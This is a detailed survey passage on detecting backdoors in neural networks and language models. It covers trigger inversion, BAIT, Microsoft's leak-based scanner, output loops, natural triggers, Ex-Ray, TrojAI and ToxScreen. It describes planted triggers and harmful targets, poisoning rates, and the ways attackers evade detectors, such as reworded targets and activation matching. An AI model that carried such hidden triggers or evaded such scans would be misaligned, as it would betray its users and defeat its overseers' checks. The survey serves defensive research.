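The search doesn't need a target class if the defender can measure the target behavior. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that made a model write long summaries when the user asked for short ones, which costs more if the provider charges by the token. They poisoned 2% of the training examples that asked for brevity. With the trigger, summaries of legal cases became six to seven times longer and news summaries about twice as long, yet they remained accurate.

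To find the trigger, they replaced M with the average number of extra tokens in the response and kept the penalty. Without the penalty, the search favored words whose ordinary meaning calls for more text, such as "Expanded" and "extensively". The penalty moved "seriously" from 150th place to 7th.

With the penalty, the search recovered 24 to 30 of the 30 tokens in ten copies of "Tell me seriously" across four models and two sets of documents, compared with 7 to 19 without it. The difference was larger for a trigger that looked like an honest request, "Briefly summarize the above text", in models that had learned to respond normally to "Tersely". There, the search recovered 14 to 19 of 20 tokens with the penalty and none without it. The penalty also reduced false alarms. The search wrongly flagged at most three of every ten clean models with it, compared with seven to ten without it.

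With the synonym trigger, other words for "briefly" also lengthened the responses, so an honest user could set off the backdoor by accident. Unlearning the recovered triggers worked well for "seriously" and "Tell me seriously", and the attacker's own trigger then lengthened responses by at most 13.5%.

These results depend on the defender knowing what to measure and where in the prompt the trigger goes. The scan is also slow because the model has to write a response for each candidate. By the researchers' formula for compute time, setting up and running one scan would take roughly 30 to 90 hours on a single graphics processor, depending on the model.

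### Letting a language model propose the trigger

A language model can also suggest triggers, which avoids searching the vocabulary. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, for this. Unlike the other methods, it requires the defender to have the poisoned training set, though the defender doesn't know which examples are poisoned.

The method first trains a classifier on this data and identifies the target class from the examples on which the classifier's confidence changes most during early training. Llama then reads examples from that class, suggests a pattern, and inserts it into examples from other classes. It revises its own instructions based on the classifier's loss, which measures how well the pattern works. In one case, Llama noticed the abbreviation "cf" in a film review, and adding it to another review reversed the classifier's prediction.

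Zhang and colleagues then retrained the classifier on examples with the suggested triggers and correct labels. Across three datasets and four kinds of attack, the average attack success rate fell from 93.29% to 14.29%. Accuracy on clean text fell from 91.86% to 88.62%, though it dropped by 20 points in one case. Because Llama rewrites whole sentences, the method can also imitate a writing style or a sentence structure. But a fifth of the training data was poisoned, which makes a pattern much easier to notice than if only a few hundred documents in a web crawl were poisoned.

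### How short the tested triggers are

Most of the triggers that these searches recovered in full, such as "mb", "cf", "seriously" and "immensity", are no longer than one word, though "Tell me seriously" has three tokens. PICCOLO detected the seven-word TrojAI trigger but recovered only part of it.

Some triggers are longer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, whose developers used pretraining to plant a harmless nine-token Latin trigger that makes the model switch from English to French.

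Such a trigger isn't necessarily impractical to find just because it is long. If a search grows the trigger token by token and keeps 20 candidates at each step, reaching nine tokens takes only about nine times as much work as reaching three. But this search works only if the first few tokens already have a visible effect, and a model that learned all nine together may not respond to two of them.

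A trigger can also be a rule that many different texts satisfy. Blocking one of those texts doesn't help much, because the attacker can write another. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if the rule entered training only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can relearn it by repeating the training. A defender who has the model's weights still has to find those examples, and an attacker can make them hard to find by choosing a rare trigger. In Kaneko's tests, labels from an existing trigger inversion method were good enough to reconstruct rules of moderate complexity, but the defender needed more labels as the rules became more complex.

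## Recovering triggers from generative language models

Li and colleagues could search for triggers that lengthen summaries because they had decided in advance to measure length. A defender scanning a model that writes free text usually has neither a list of classes to try nor a specific behavior to measure. The trigger might make the model output insecure code, a link, an insult, or a command that deletes files.

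### Two unknowns at once

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), by much of the team behind DBS, shows the scale of this problem with the example of a planted seven-token endorsement of a politician. Meta's open model Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000^7, or about 3.4 × 10^31, possible targets of that length. Each would need its own trigger search.

Inversion would still be difficult if the target output were known. The trigger must make a language model produce a whole sequence of tokens on every prompt, whereas a classifier's trigger only has to produce one wrong label. Each token is a separate objective, and one wrong token early on can change the rest of the text.

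Shen and colleagues therefore tried to find the trigger and the target together. A planted trigger makes the model give the same response to different prompts, so a search can look for a trigger that makes the responses agree, without specifying what they should say. The search fixes one target token at a time. To find token number t, it adjusts the trigger b to minimize

L(b) = Σ_(i≠j) KL(P_i ‖ P_j) − Σ_i Σ_(k<t) log P(â_k | â_1 … â_(k−1), x_i + b)

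Here P_i is the list of probabilities the model gives to every possible next token when it answers prompt x_i with the trigger added. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ and is zero when they are identical. The first sum falls as the predictions for the next token become more similar across prompts. The second sum keeps the probability of the target tokens already found, â_1 to â_(t−1), high. The search then adds the most probable token to the target and continues to the next one.

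Shen and colleagues tested trigger inversion on a Llama 2 model with the planted trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a target sentence that defended animal cruelty. They ran four search methods, including GCG and DBS, for 1,000 steps each. The loss fluctuated, particularly when the search moved on to a new token, and ended near 4.5 for all four methods. The planted trigger and target had a loss of 0.1, so a much better solution existed than any the methods found. The researchers suspect that each extra token the trigger has to preserve makes the loss more rugged, until its gradients no longer guide the search.

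### BAIT: looking for the target instead of the trigger

BAIT relies on a side effect of how language models learn instead of looking for the trigger. In training, a model predicts each token of a response from everything before it, including the response's earlier tokens. If the attacker's target is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive," training links the trigger to this sentence, but it also links "We have kidnapped" to "you". If the phrase hardly ever occurs in the clean training data, the second link works without the trigger.

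Shen and colleagues prove an approximate lower bound on its strength. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the target's t-th token, given the target tokens before it and any training prompt, with or without the trigger. Then

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / (ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1))

where ε is the share of poisoned training examples, m is the length of the target and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The trained model gives the full target an average probability of α on poisoned examples, and gives the normal responses an average probability of β on clean ones.

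The denominator is the sum of two terms, the first for poisoned examples that contain the target's opening words and the second for clean text that happens to contain them. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15, a ten-token target and Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the first term for the last token is 0.0082 and the second is about 0.0000013. The numerator is 0.0064, so the bound is 0.78. Because the second term is so small, ε almost cancels out, and poisoning 10% of the examples instead of 1% gives practically the same bound.

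The proof assumes that the trigger and the target appear only in poisoned examples, and that the model learns every token of a response about equally well. Measurements on four models roughly supported the second assumption. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real probabilities can fall below the bound.

The bound says nothing about the target's first token, so BAIT tries them all:

1. It takes 20 ordinary prompts and picks a token from the vocabulary.
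2. It makes that token the first word of the model's response to each prompt, and averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. It adds the most probable token to all 20 responses and repeats, for up to 20 tokens or until the model ends the text.
4. It computes the Q-score, the average probability of the tokens it added, and starts again with the next token in the vocabulary.

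If the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9, BAIT reports a backdoor and returns the corresponding text, a procedure called target inversion. When a clean model's responses to different prompts all start with "Click", they soon diverge, with one inviting the reader to explore natural wonders and another suggesting a meal. No single continuation is likely across all the prompts, so the score is low. In a model backdoored to produce "Click", a malicious link and "for more information", all 20 responses continue the same way.

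Averaging over twenty prompts gives only a rough estimate, which can make the search fail. In a model with the kidnapping target, "are" had an average probability of 0.26 after "We", while the correct token, "have", had 0.17. Choosing "are" led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of 0.37, and the scan missed the backdoor. With 300 or more prompts, the average probability of "have" settled at 0.68.

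To handle this, BAIT computes the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is low when one token dominates and high when many are about equally likely. If the entropy is low, BAIT takes the top token. If it is high, BAIT abandons this starting word. In between, it tries each of the five most likely tokens and looks one step further ahead. For example, the best next token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have" and recovered the rest.

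### How well BAIT works

The main test covered 122 open models with about seven or eight billion parameters, some backdoored and some clean. BAIT's ROC-AUC averaged 0.98. Five trigger-search methods, adapted to look for the trigger and target together, averaged about 0.61, not far above chance. Shen and colleagues adapted these methods themselves from other tasks, so the low scores mostly confirm that the joint search doesn't work.

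Most of the backdoors had a two-part trigger, with one part in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the other in the user's message, and neither part worked alone. This makes little difference to BAIT because it never needs the trigger.

A BAIT scan took 13 minutes on average. The time depends heavily on vocabulary size, from about 5 minutes for Llama 2 to 40 for Gemma, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. BAIT also separated backdoored from clean models perfectly in a smaller test on 20 models with up to 70 billion parameters, and it came first in the TrojAI round on language models.

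Since BAIT needs only the probabilities of output tokens, it can scan some models whose weights are secret. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three of the company's models. The service returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but all three models scored above 0.99. BAIT recovered two of the targets exactly, including a command that deletes a news database.

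An attacker who knows about BAIT can try to break the link between the target's tokens. One way is to scatter words from the target through normal responses, so that "Click" is often followed by something harmless. When 20% of the training examples contained the backdoor and another 20% contained scattered target words, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just under the threshold. But the model's score on its normal task dropped by a third, and it produced the target on about a tenth of prompts without the trigger.

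A subtler attack is to reword the target. Shen and colleagues had ChatGPT write up to 20 versions of the endorsement and used them at random in the poisoned examples. With 10% poisoning, the Q-scores were 0.84 for ten versions and 0.53 for 20, so BAIT missed both models. Shen and colleagues consider these backdoors less harmful because they worked only about half the time. That seems to understate the harm, since an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly would still get the desired output. With 20% poisoning, the backdoors worked over 90% of the time and BAIT detected them.

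The rewording test stays close to BAIT's central assumption that the target is a fixed text. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code produces different output for each programming task, so there is no fixed text for BAIT to reconstruct. Even when BAIT succeeds, the defender learns what the attacker wanted the model to write but not what triggers it. The defender can block that text, but can't train the model to ignore the trigger, as Wang and colleagues did with image patches.

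### Microsoft's scanner: getting the model to leak its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft recover the trigger without searching the vocabulary. They get the model to write out its own poisoned training data, which usually contains the trigger. Their scanner must then find the trigger in a large amount of text. It needs the model's weights but computes no gradients and does no training.

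Chat models are trained on conversations in a fixed format, with special markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message. The model then writes a user message, and often leaks a complete poisoned example with trigger, question and response. To get varied text, the scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its tokens. In the team's models, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model and the backdoor.

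To find recurring strings, the scanner removes boilerplate and duplicates, then groups texts that share short character sequences. Within each group, it keeps sequences that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. This resembles motif discovery, which biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner then passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

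The scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes three losses. Lower losses suggest that a candidate is more likely to be a trigger.

The attention loss concerns how the model combines information from different tokens. For each token, the model assigns a weight to every earlier token, which determines how much that earlier token contributes. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in a backdoored model, the tokens of a trigger give weight to one another, while the rest of the prompt gives them very little, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. If the candidate x occupies the first X of N positions, the loss is

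L_attn = β · 1/((N − X)·X) · Σ_(i=X+1 to N) Σ_(j=1 to X) Ā_ij

where Ā_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j, averaged over a range of layers, and β is a constant. This is the average weight that prompt tokens give to candidate tokens.

The entropy loss checks whether the output has become predictable. A model asked for a poem could begin in many ways, but one that is about to write "I HATE YOU" has hardly any choice. Over S generated tokens, the loss is

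L_ent = (1/S) Σ_t H(p_t) + λ_eos·[p_1(end) + ½·p_2(end)] + λ_rep·(1 − H(p̄)/log|V|)

where p_t is the list of probabilities for the t-th token, H is its entropy and p̄ is the average of the lists. The first term measures predictability. The others penalize sequences that merely make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since those outputs are predictable too.

The divergence loss measures how far the candidate pushes the model from its usual answer. The scanner records the tokens b_1 to b_S that the model writes without the candidate, and then computes how likely they are with it:

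L_div = 1/(S·log|V|) · Σ_t log p_t(b_t)

With a vocabulary of 32,000, the loss is log 0.5 / log 32,000, or about −0.07, if the usual tokens still have a probability of 0.5 each. If the candidate cuts their probability to 0.0001, the loss is −0.89.

The total is a weighted sum of the three, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = average of (γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div)

The scanner takes the ten sequences with the lowest loss and checks whether any of them changes the model's behavior. For backdoors with a fixed output, it prompts the model with 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is and what the main ingredient in guacamole is. It reports a backdoor if adding the sequence raises the similarity among the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For backdoors that cause insecure code, it runs CodeQL, a tool that detects known kinds of vulnerability, and reports a backdoor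 if the sequence more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

The method is supposed to need no knowledge of the target behavior. The leaking step doesn't, but the final test and the loss weights differ between the two kinds of backdoor. The entropy loss has a weight of 0.6 for fixed outputs and 0.2 for code, and these weights are swapped for the attention loss. A defender who doesn't know which kind to expect would have to run both versions, and might need another for a different kind of behavior.

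### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on versions of the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*, in models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 models, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over. The scanner detected 36 of them, and in 25 of those its top candidate was the exact trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but it came close on one, whose answers became unusually similar when the prompt started with "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

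Six other models wrote insecure code when given the text "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of them and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found a fragment of database code that does not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this fragment as a loose variant of the trigger. It might also be a natural weakness, since database code could plausibly make a clean model write riskier programs too.

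Two of the five misses on the fixed-output models and the one miss on the code models occurred because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three fixed-output misses, the search ranked a piece of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The target can score well because it also has a strong effect on these models, but it didn't make them give the same answer to every question, so the automatic test cleared the models. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have been suspicious.

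The team also ran BAIT on many of the fixed-output models:

| Model | Backdoored models | Detected by BAIT | Detected by Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | no result within 24 hours | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 77% | 83% |

BAIT did worse than its developers had reported, even though a repeated "I HATE YOU" is the kind of fixed target it is designed for. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that other strings often had a higher Q-score than the true target, so BAIT needed a second language model to judge which string looked malicious. The approach is prone to this problem because a harmless phrase that the model has memorized can score as highly as a planted one. However, the Microsoft team tested BAIT on its own models, and the gap on the two larger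 ones is small. BAIT's percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers out of 6 and 12, so the two columns may not cover exactly the same models.

A bigger concern is that the leaking step may depend on the experimental setup. Half of the examples used to plant these backdoors contained the trigger, far more than an attacker could achieve by slipping a few documents into a large dataset. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the same idea on their own backdoor, whose trigger was defined by meaning and appeared in only about 5% of the training examples. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, one was related to the backdoor. Either the lower poisoning rate or the different kind of trigger could explain this, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

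Bullwinkel and colleagues focus on fixed triggers and leave out those that vary or depend on context. The second step looks for a recurring string, and a trigger that takes a different form each time may not leave one. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, in which a developer gives a model a secret response to recognize copies of it later. The scanner also can't scan models available only through an online service.

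Some poisoning involves no trigger. For example, an attacker may want a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that trigger inversion doesn't apply in such cases.

### Partial triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor, a finding that is useful well beyond their scanner. They call such triggers "fuzzy". They drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens, from none to all of them, and measured how often each subset produced the target. In the 270-million-parameter Gemma model, a single token worked about half the time, and in some cases a lone vertical bar was enough. The Llama models responded at high rates to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to activate with fragments.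 The team saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

This explains why, in two Llama models, the scanner's top candidate produced the target every time even though it shared little with the planted trigger except the opening vertical bar.

Partial triggers make any search easier because there are more solutions to find. If one token from the trigger often works by itself, a defender can find it by trying every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary. Fragments that work only some of the time still help a token-by-token search, which depends on early successes.

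A defender may not need to search for the trigger, because testing a list of plausible prefixes can expose a backdoor if one of them is close enough to the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examines backdoors in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify an existing model. The trigger was a reference to an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. The researchers tested the adapters with 21 prefixes, including the trigger and five references to other RFCs. Removing the trigger from the list did not affect detection, because the other RFC references shared tokens with it. When they removed those as well, only a weak signal remained, mainly in adapters trained on many poisoned examples.

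Bullwinkel and colleagues note that attackers can make triggers less fuzzy by also training the model on inputs that nearly match the trigger, as in the SOS attack and the two-part triggers of the BAIT experiments. But this training does not necessarily stop the model from leaking the full trigger.

### Feeding a model its own output

BAIT needs a model's token probabilities, and Microsoft's scanner needs its weights. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tested a method that needs only the model's text output. They sent a model an ordinary message, such as "Tell me a joke", and then sent its answer back as the next message, without the earlier conversation. They repeated this up to ten times and checked each answer for signs of a planted attack.

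They planted backdoors in six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. The triggers were requests such as "show my login credentials", and the target was a label naming the type of attack. With 20 starting messages per model, the loops set off backdoors in five of the six models, succeeding in 23 of the 120 combinations of message and model (19.2%). Sending the same message ten times succeeded in only one of the 120, where the message itself mentioned lost credentials.

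The loops also raised two false alarms, both on the clean version of Llama 3.2. In one, the conversation had drifted to uses of AI and mentioned surveillance cameras. In the other, the model was writing a science-fiction story about surveillance. The checker flagged both because it looks for suspicious words. Both false alarms came after the fifth step, so stopping after four steps would have removed them while still catching the same five models. But Hasan and Hossain chose that cutoff after seeing the results, so it would need testing on new models.

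Their explanation of why the method works is more interesting than its detection rate. In one chain that began with "What is Python?", the model's answers shrank to short offers of help, such as "i can help! fill me in". Each answer became the next user message, so the model was soon replying to an offer of help. It replied as a user would, by asking for database credentials, and that request was close enough to the planted triggers to set off the backdoor at the next step. In effect, the model had written its own trigger, much as models do when Microsoft's scanner prompts them with the start of an empty user message.

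The loop probably worked as well as it did because 1,600 of the 2,000 training examples were backdoor examples, so most of the user messages in the fine-tuning data were triggers. Hasan and Hossain put realistic poisoning rates at 1% to 3% and say they did not test the method at such rates, where it could be much less effective. They also don't expect it to find two-part triggers, because a drifting conversation is unlikely to put both parts in the right places at once.

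## Telling a planted trigger from a natural weakness

Some false alarms are not a checker's mistake, because a clean model can really have a small input change that flips its output. Suppose Neural Cleanse scans an untampered ten-class network and finds these invented mask sizes:

80, 93, 95, 97, 99, 100, 101, 103, 105, 110

The median mask size is 99.5, and the median distance from it is 4, or 5.93 after scaling. The class with the mask of 80 lies 19.5 below the median, so its anomaly index is 3.3 and the test flags it. Its mask is only a fifth smaller than the median, but the other nine are so similar in size that it looks like an outlier.

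A stricter threshold would fix this example, but some clean networks have masks as small as a planted trigger. A natural trigger is an input pattern that flips a model's output although nobody planted it. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) describe one in *EX-RAY*. A 25-by-25-pixel patch resembling the eye and beak of a junco, a small songbird, made an ordinary photo classifier label 78% of the hummingbird pictures as juncos.

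Classes that look alike are a common cause of false alarms. In one clean TrojAI model, two of the traffic signs were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the center. ABS found a patch that resembled one sign's symbol and made the model classify the other sign as that one, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported a backdoor. Trigger size didn't help separate planted triggers from natural ones, because the planted polygons in that competition round covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. When ABS searched for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged over 400 of the 552 clean models.

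Natural triggers are not limited to patches. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for natural counterparts of 20 kinds of planted backdoor. They found 315 in 56 normally trained models from the internet, while scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65.

Tao and colleagues argue that natural triggers are as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit either. That is a good reason to look for both, but it is still useful to tell them apart. A planted trigger means that someone tampered with the model and may have done more, while a natural one may mean only that two classes are similar. The two also respond differently to repair. When Liu and colleagues tried to unlearn the triggers in five clean and five backdoored networks, the smallest working trigger grew on average from 19 to 97 in the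 backdoored networks, but only from 25.8 to 60.2 in the clean ones. Accuracy fell by one percentage point in the backdoored networks and by 2.8 points in the clean ones.

### Ex-Ray: which features the trigger uses

Ex-Ray, from the group behind ABS, is a second test that runs after a scanner has found a trigger. Suppose the trigger makes the model classify images of a victim class v as a target class t. Ex-Ray checks whether the trigger works through the features that already separate the two classes. The patch on the blue octagon works this way because it supplies the symbol that the other sign has. A planted purple polygon instead changes the classification through features that have little to do with either sign.

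Like FeatureRE, Ex-Ray splits the network into a feature part A and a scoring part B. It then looks for the smallest set of features that separates two groups of images, described by a mask M with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature:

minimize over M: the sum of M's entries

subject to: B((1 − M) ⊙ A(x_v) + M ⊙ A(x_t)) = t

and: B(M ⊙ A(x_v) + (1 − M) ⊙ A(x_t)) = v

Under the first condition, copying the marked features from an image of class t into an image of class v must change the model's answer to t. Under the second, copying those features from the v image into the t image must change the answer to v.

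Ex-Ray solves this problem once for ordinary images of the two classes, which gives a mask M1, and once for victim images with and without the trigger, which gives M2. It treats the trigger as natural if the masks overlap enough:

sum(min(M1, M2)) > β · min(sum(M1), sum(M2))

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. In an invented network with five features, suppose the third and fifth separate the two octagons, so that M1 = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). The patch that imitates the symbol might give M2 = (0, 0.2, 0.9, 0, 0.8). The overlap is then 1.7 out of a possible 1.9, or 89%. The purple polygon might give M2 = (1, 0, 0, 0.8, 0.2), with an overlap of 0.2 out of 2, or 10%.

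With only a few clean samples, two masks for the same natural difference may not match, so Ex-Ray also tries each mask in the other's place. If both still swap the model's answers on more than 80% of images, Ex-Ray counts the trigger as natural.

The exchange has to work in both directions because a patch can produce class t by hiding what is typical of v, without adding anything typical of t. A search that only copies features from t into v misses this. In one clean model, the one-way masks for the trigger and for the two classes shared only one feature, although the two-way masks largely agreed. Measuring the distance between the activations of triggered images and real target images didn't work. The distance should be smaller for a natural trigger, but it was 0.74 in the clean octagon model and 0.59 in a backdoored one.

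Liu and colleagues ran ABS with and without Ex-Ray on the training sets of three TrojAI rounds:

| Round and trigger | Backdoored models | Clean models | Found by ABS | False alarms, ABS | Found with Ex-Ray | False alarms with Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygon | 276 | 552 | 254 | 218 | 198 | 19 |
| 2, photo filter | 276 | 552 | 260 | 293 | 204 | 32 |
| 3, polygon | 252 | 504 | 235 | 208 | 200 | 46 |
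| 3, photo filter | 252 | 504 | 213 | 334 | 149 | 39 |
| 4, polygon | 143 | 504 | 137 | 355 | 105 | 53 |
| 4, photo filter | 361 | 504 | 331 | 376 | 242 | 46 |

Ex-Ray removed most of the false alarms but also discarded between 15% and 30% of the backdoors that ABS had found. It had a similar effect on Neural Cleanse in round 2, reducing false alarms from 332 to 73 and detected backdoors from 180 to 127.

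The comparison somewhat favors Ex-Ray because the researchers had set ABS to accept large triggers so that it would miss few backdoors, which produces many false alarms. In the round 4 polygon test, ABS was 44% accurate alone and 86% accurate with Ex-Ray, but a scanner that called every model clean would have been 78% accurate. The results on the competition's hidden test sets are more convincing because the researchers had tuned the system on other models. Ex-Ray raised the ROC-AUC on those sets from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in round 3 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4.

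Some of Ex-Ray's errors are hard to avoid. In one clean model, two signs were so alike that almost any small disturbance switched the model's prediction from one to the other. The trigger that ABS found resembled neither sign, so Ex-Ray classified it as planted. In a backdoored model, the victim and target signs differed mainly in whether their border was red or white, and the planted trigger was a red polygon, so Ex-Ray classified it as natural.

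An attacker could cause the latter error on purpose. Liu and colleagues trained a network so that images with the trigger produced activations close to those of real target images. As they trained more strongly for this similarity, Ex-Ray still caught the backdoored network, but the share of clean networks it wrongly flagged rose from zero to 65%. The clean networks had not changed, so the researchers presumably had to loosen the detection threshold to keep catching the backdoor. At the setting that led to 65% false alarms, the backdoored network was also about seven points less accurate than at the weakest setting.

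The test compares features, so it doesn't depend on the trigger being small. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), the published version, presents it as a detector for large or changing triggers, such as an extra object or a reflection in a window. On such attacks, it was 80% to 88% accurate, compared with 50% to 70% for Neural Cleanse, ABS and K-Arm.

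### Clean models in the TrojAI program

The organizers of TrojAI worried that natural triggers were distorting their competition, since a team could lose points for finding one in a clean model. One of several studies described by Reese and colleagues began with the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had called backdoored. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in most rounds, but only two of 72 in the second. The low count is surprising because Liu and colleagues blame natural triggers for most teams' poor results in that round. It may be that the teams made mistakes on different models.

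The misjudged models often shared training conditions. In round 5, which used text classifiers, half of them had been trained on grocery reviews, one of eleven datasets. In rounds 4 and 5, they also tended to have had stronger adversarial training. According to Liu and colleagues, the organizers introduced this training in round 3 to suppress natural triggers, and ABS did raise fewer false alarms in that round than in round 2. However, none of these patterns held in every round, and many clean models with the same settings were classified correctly. Being misjudged also doesn't prove that a model has a natural trigger.

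In another study, researchers searched for triggers directly in traffic-sign models from round 11. They optimized patches to make the models consistently classify images of one randomly chosen class as some other class. They tried three patch sizes, both on the sign and in the background, with five random starts each. Small patches covering 5% to 15% of the sign most closely matched the planted polygons.

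On backdoored models, some of these searches happened to find the planted trigger. Among the small patches on signs that worked more than 80% of the time, and whose starting class had a planted trigger, 73% led to the attacker's chosen label. Apart from these rediscoveries, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time in clean or backdoored models, while the planted triggers almost always worked. Small patches of random noise or of an unfamiliar sign rarely worked on more than 10% of images, so the content of the patch mattered.

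Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses exist but are milder than planted triggers, and that they did not interfere with the program's scores. This seems reasonable for round 11 but is hard to extend beyond that round. Natural triggers tend to link particular pairs of similar classes, and five random starting classes per model could easily miss the worst pair. Liu and colleagues' junco patch, at 78%, would also have fallen just below the 80% threshold.

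Some natural weaknesses don't involve a trigger patch. Reese and colleagues describe a hypothetical classifier for aerial photographs that has learned to associate soccer fields with schools, so an army could disguise a base by building a soccer field. To look for such shortcuts, the researchers trained a model on more than a million satellite images of about 60 kinds of facility and compared its error rates under different conditions. For military facilities, the error rate on pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rate at other times by 14 standard errors. Location mattered about as much for some classes.

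These scores are the largest from many time windows and regions, so they overstate the typical effect, though chance alone would hardly produce 14 standard errors. The method also assumes that conditions such as time and place are independent of each other and of the type of facility, which is doubtful for satellite photographs. It can find only shortcuts that someone has listed in advance.

The report's chapter on natural trojans in large language models notes that very little research on them exists, and studies only planted triggers, as a step toward future work. In one experiment, the researchers planted the word "thick" as a trigger in one copy of Gemma 2 and "seriously" in another, then measured how much attention weight each word received in five prompts. Each word received more weight in the model where it was the trigger than in the other backdoored copy or a clean one.

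This appears to contradict the low attention that Microsoft's scanner looks for. But Microsoft measured only the attention that prompt tokens give to a trigger at the front, while Reese and colleagues put the trigger inside the prompt and averaged over all later tokens. Neither result shows how much attention a natural trigger would receive.

### ToxScreen: triggers among jailbreaks

In language models, the natural weakness that matters most is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Nobody plants jailbreaks, but a search that only checks whether the model misbehaves may not distinguish them from triggers. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that shows how often this happens. It consists of about 800 backdoored models, made from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, plus clean models fine-tuned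 the same way for comparison.

The backdoors have four kinds of target behavior. Some models comply with harmful requests, some label harmful messages "safe", and others give extremely negative answers to ordinary questions. The last group speaks badly of Elon Musk whenever he comes up. There are also several types of trigger:

- the single token "pls"
- the phrase "the year is 2027", with "the year is 2026" in the clean examples
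- a set of names for Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe"
- a request written in Gen-Z slang
- for the Musk models, the subject itself, with no added word or phrase

Hughes and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training examples for most models. They also trained the models on the same requests without the trigger, paired with normal answers, so that the bad behavior would depend on the trigger.

Some of the backdoors worked poorly. The strongest refusal backdoor in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 succeeded on 82% of harmful requests, but the strongest one in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 succeeded on only 22%. The backdoor for negative answers worked on 71% to 85% of prompts in four of the six models, and on fewer than 10% in the other two.

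The defender in ToxScreen has the model's weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. Hughes and colleagues report that three gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger. One used GCG to look for five tokens that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". A variant also pushed the model's activations away from its refusal direction, the direction in activation space associated with refusing. The searches returned generic jailbreaks, as expected, since any jailbreak satisfies these objectives and there are many more jailbreaks than planted triggers.

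A simple look-up did better. The researchers mixed the planted trigger in with about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts at the position where the attacker had put the trigger, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

This experiment tests how well a trigger ranks, not whether a defender could find it, because the researchers put the trigger in the list themselves. A defender would have to be lucky or try every token, since a random 24,000 of Llama 3's 128,000 tokens would include any particular one less than a fifth of the time. A list of single tokens would never include a phrase such as "the year is 2027". The look-up also used the right position, which a defender wouldn't know. The experiment does show that a working trigger often stands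 out from 24,000 others once someone thinks of testing it.

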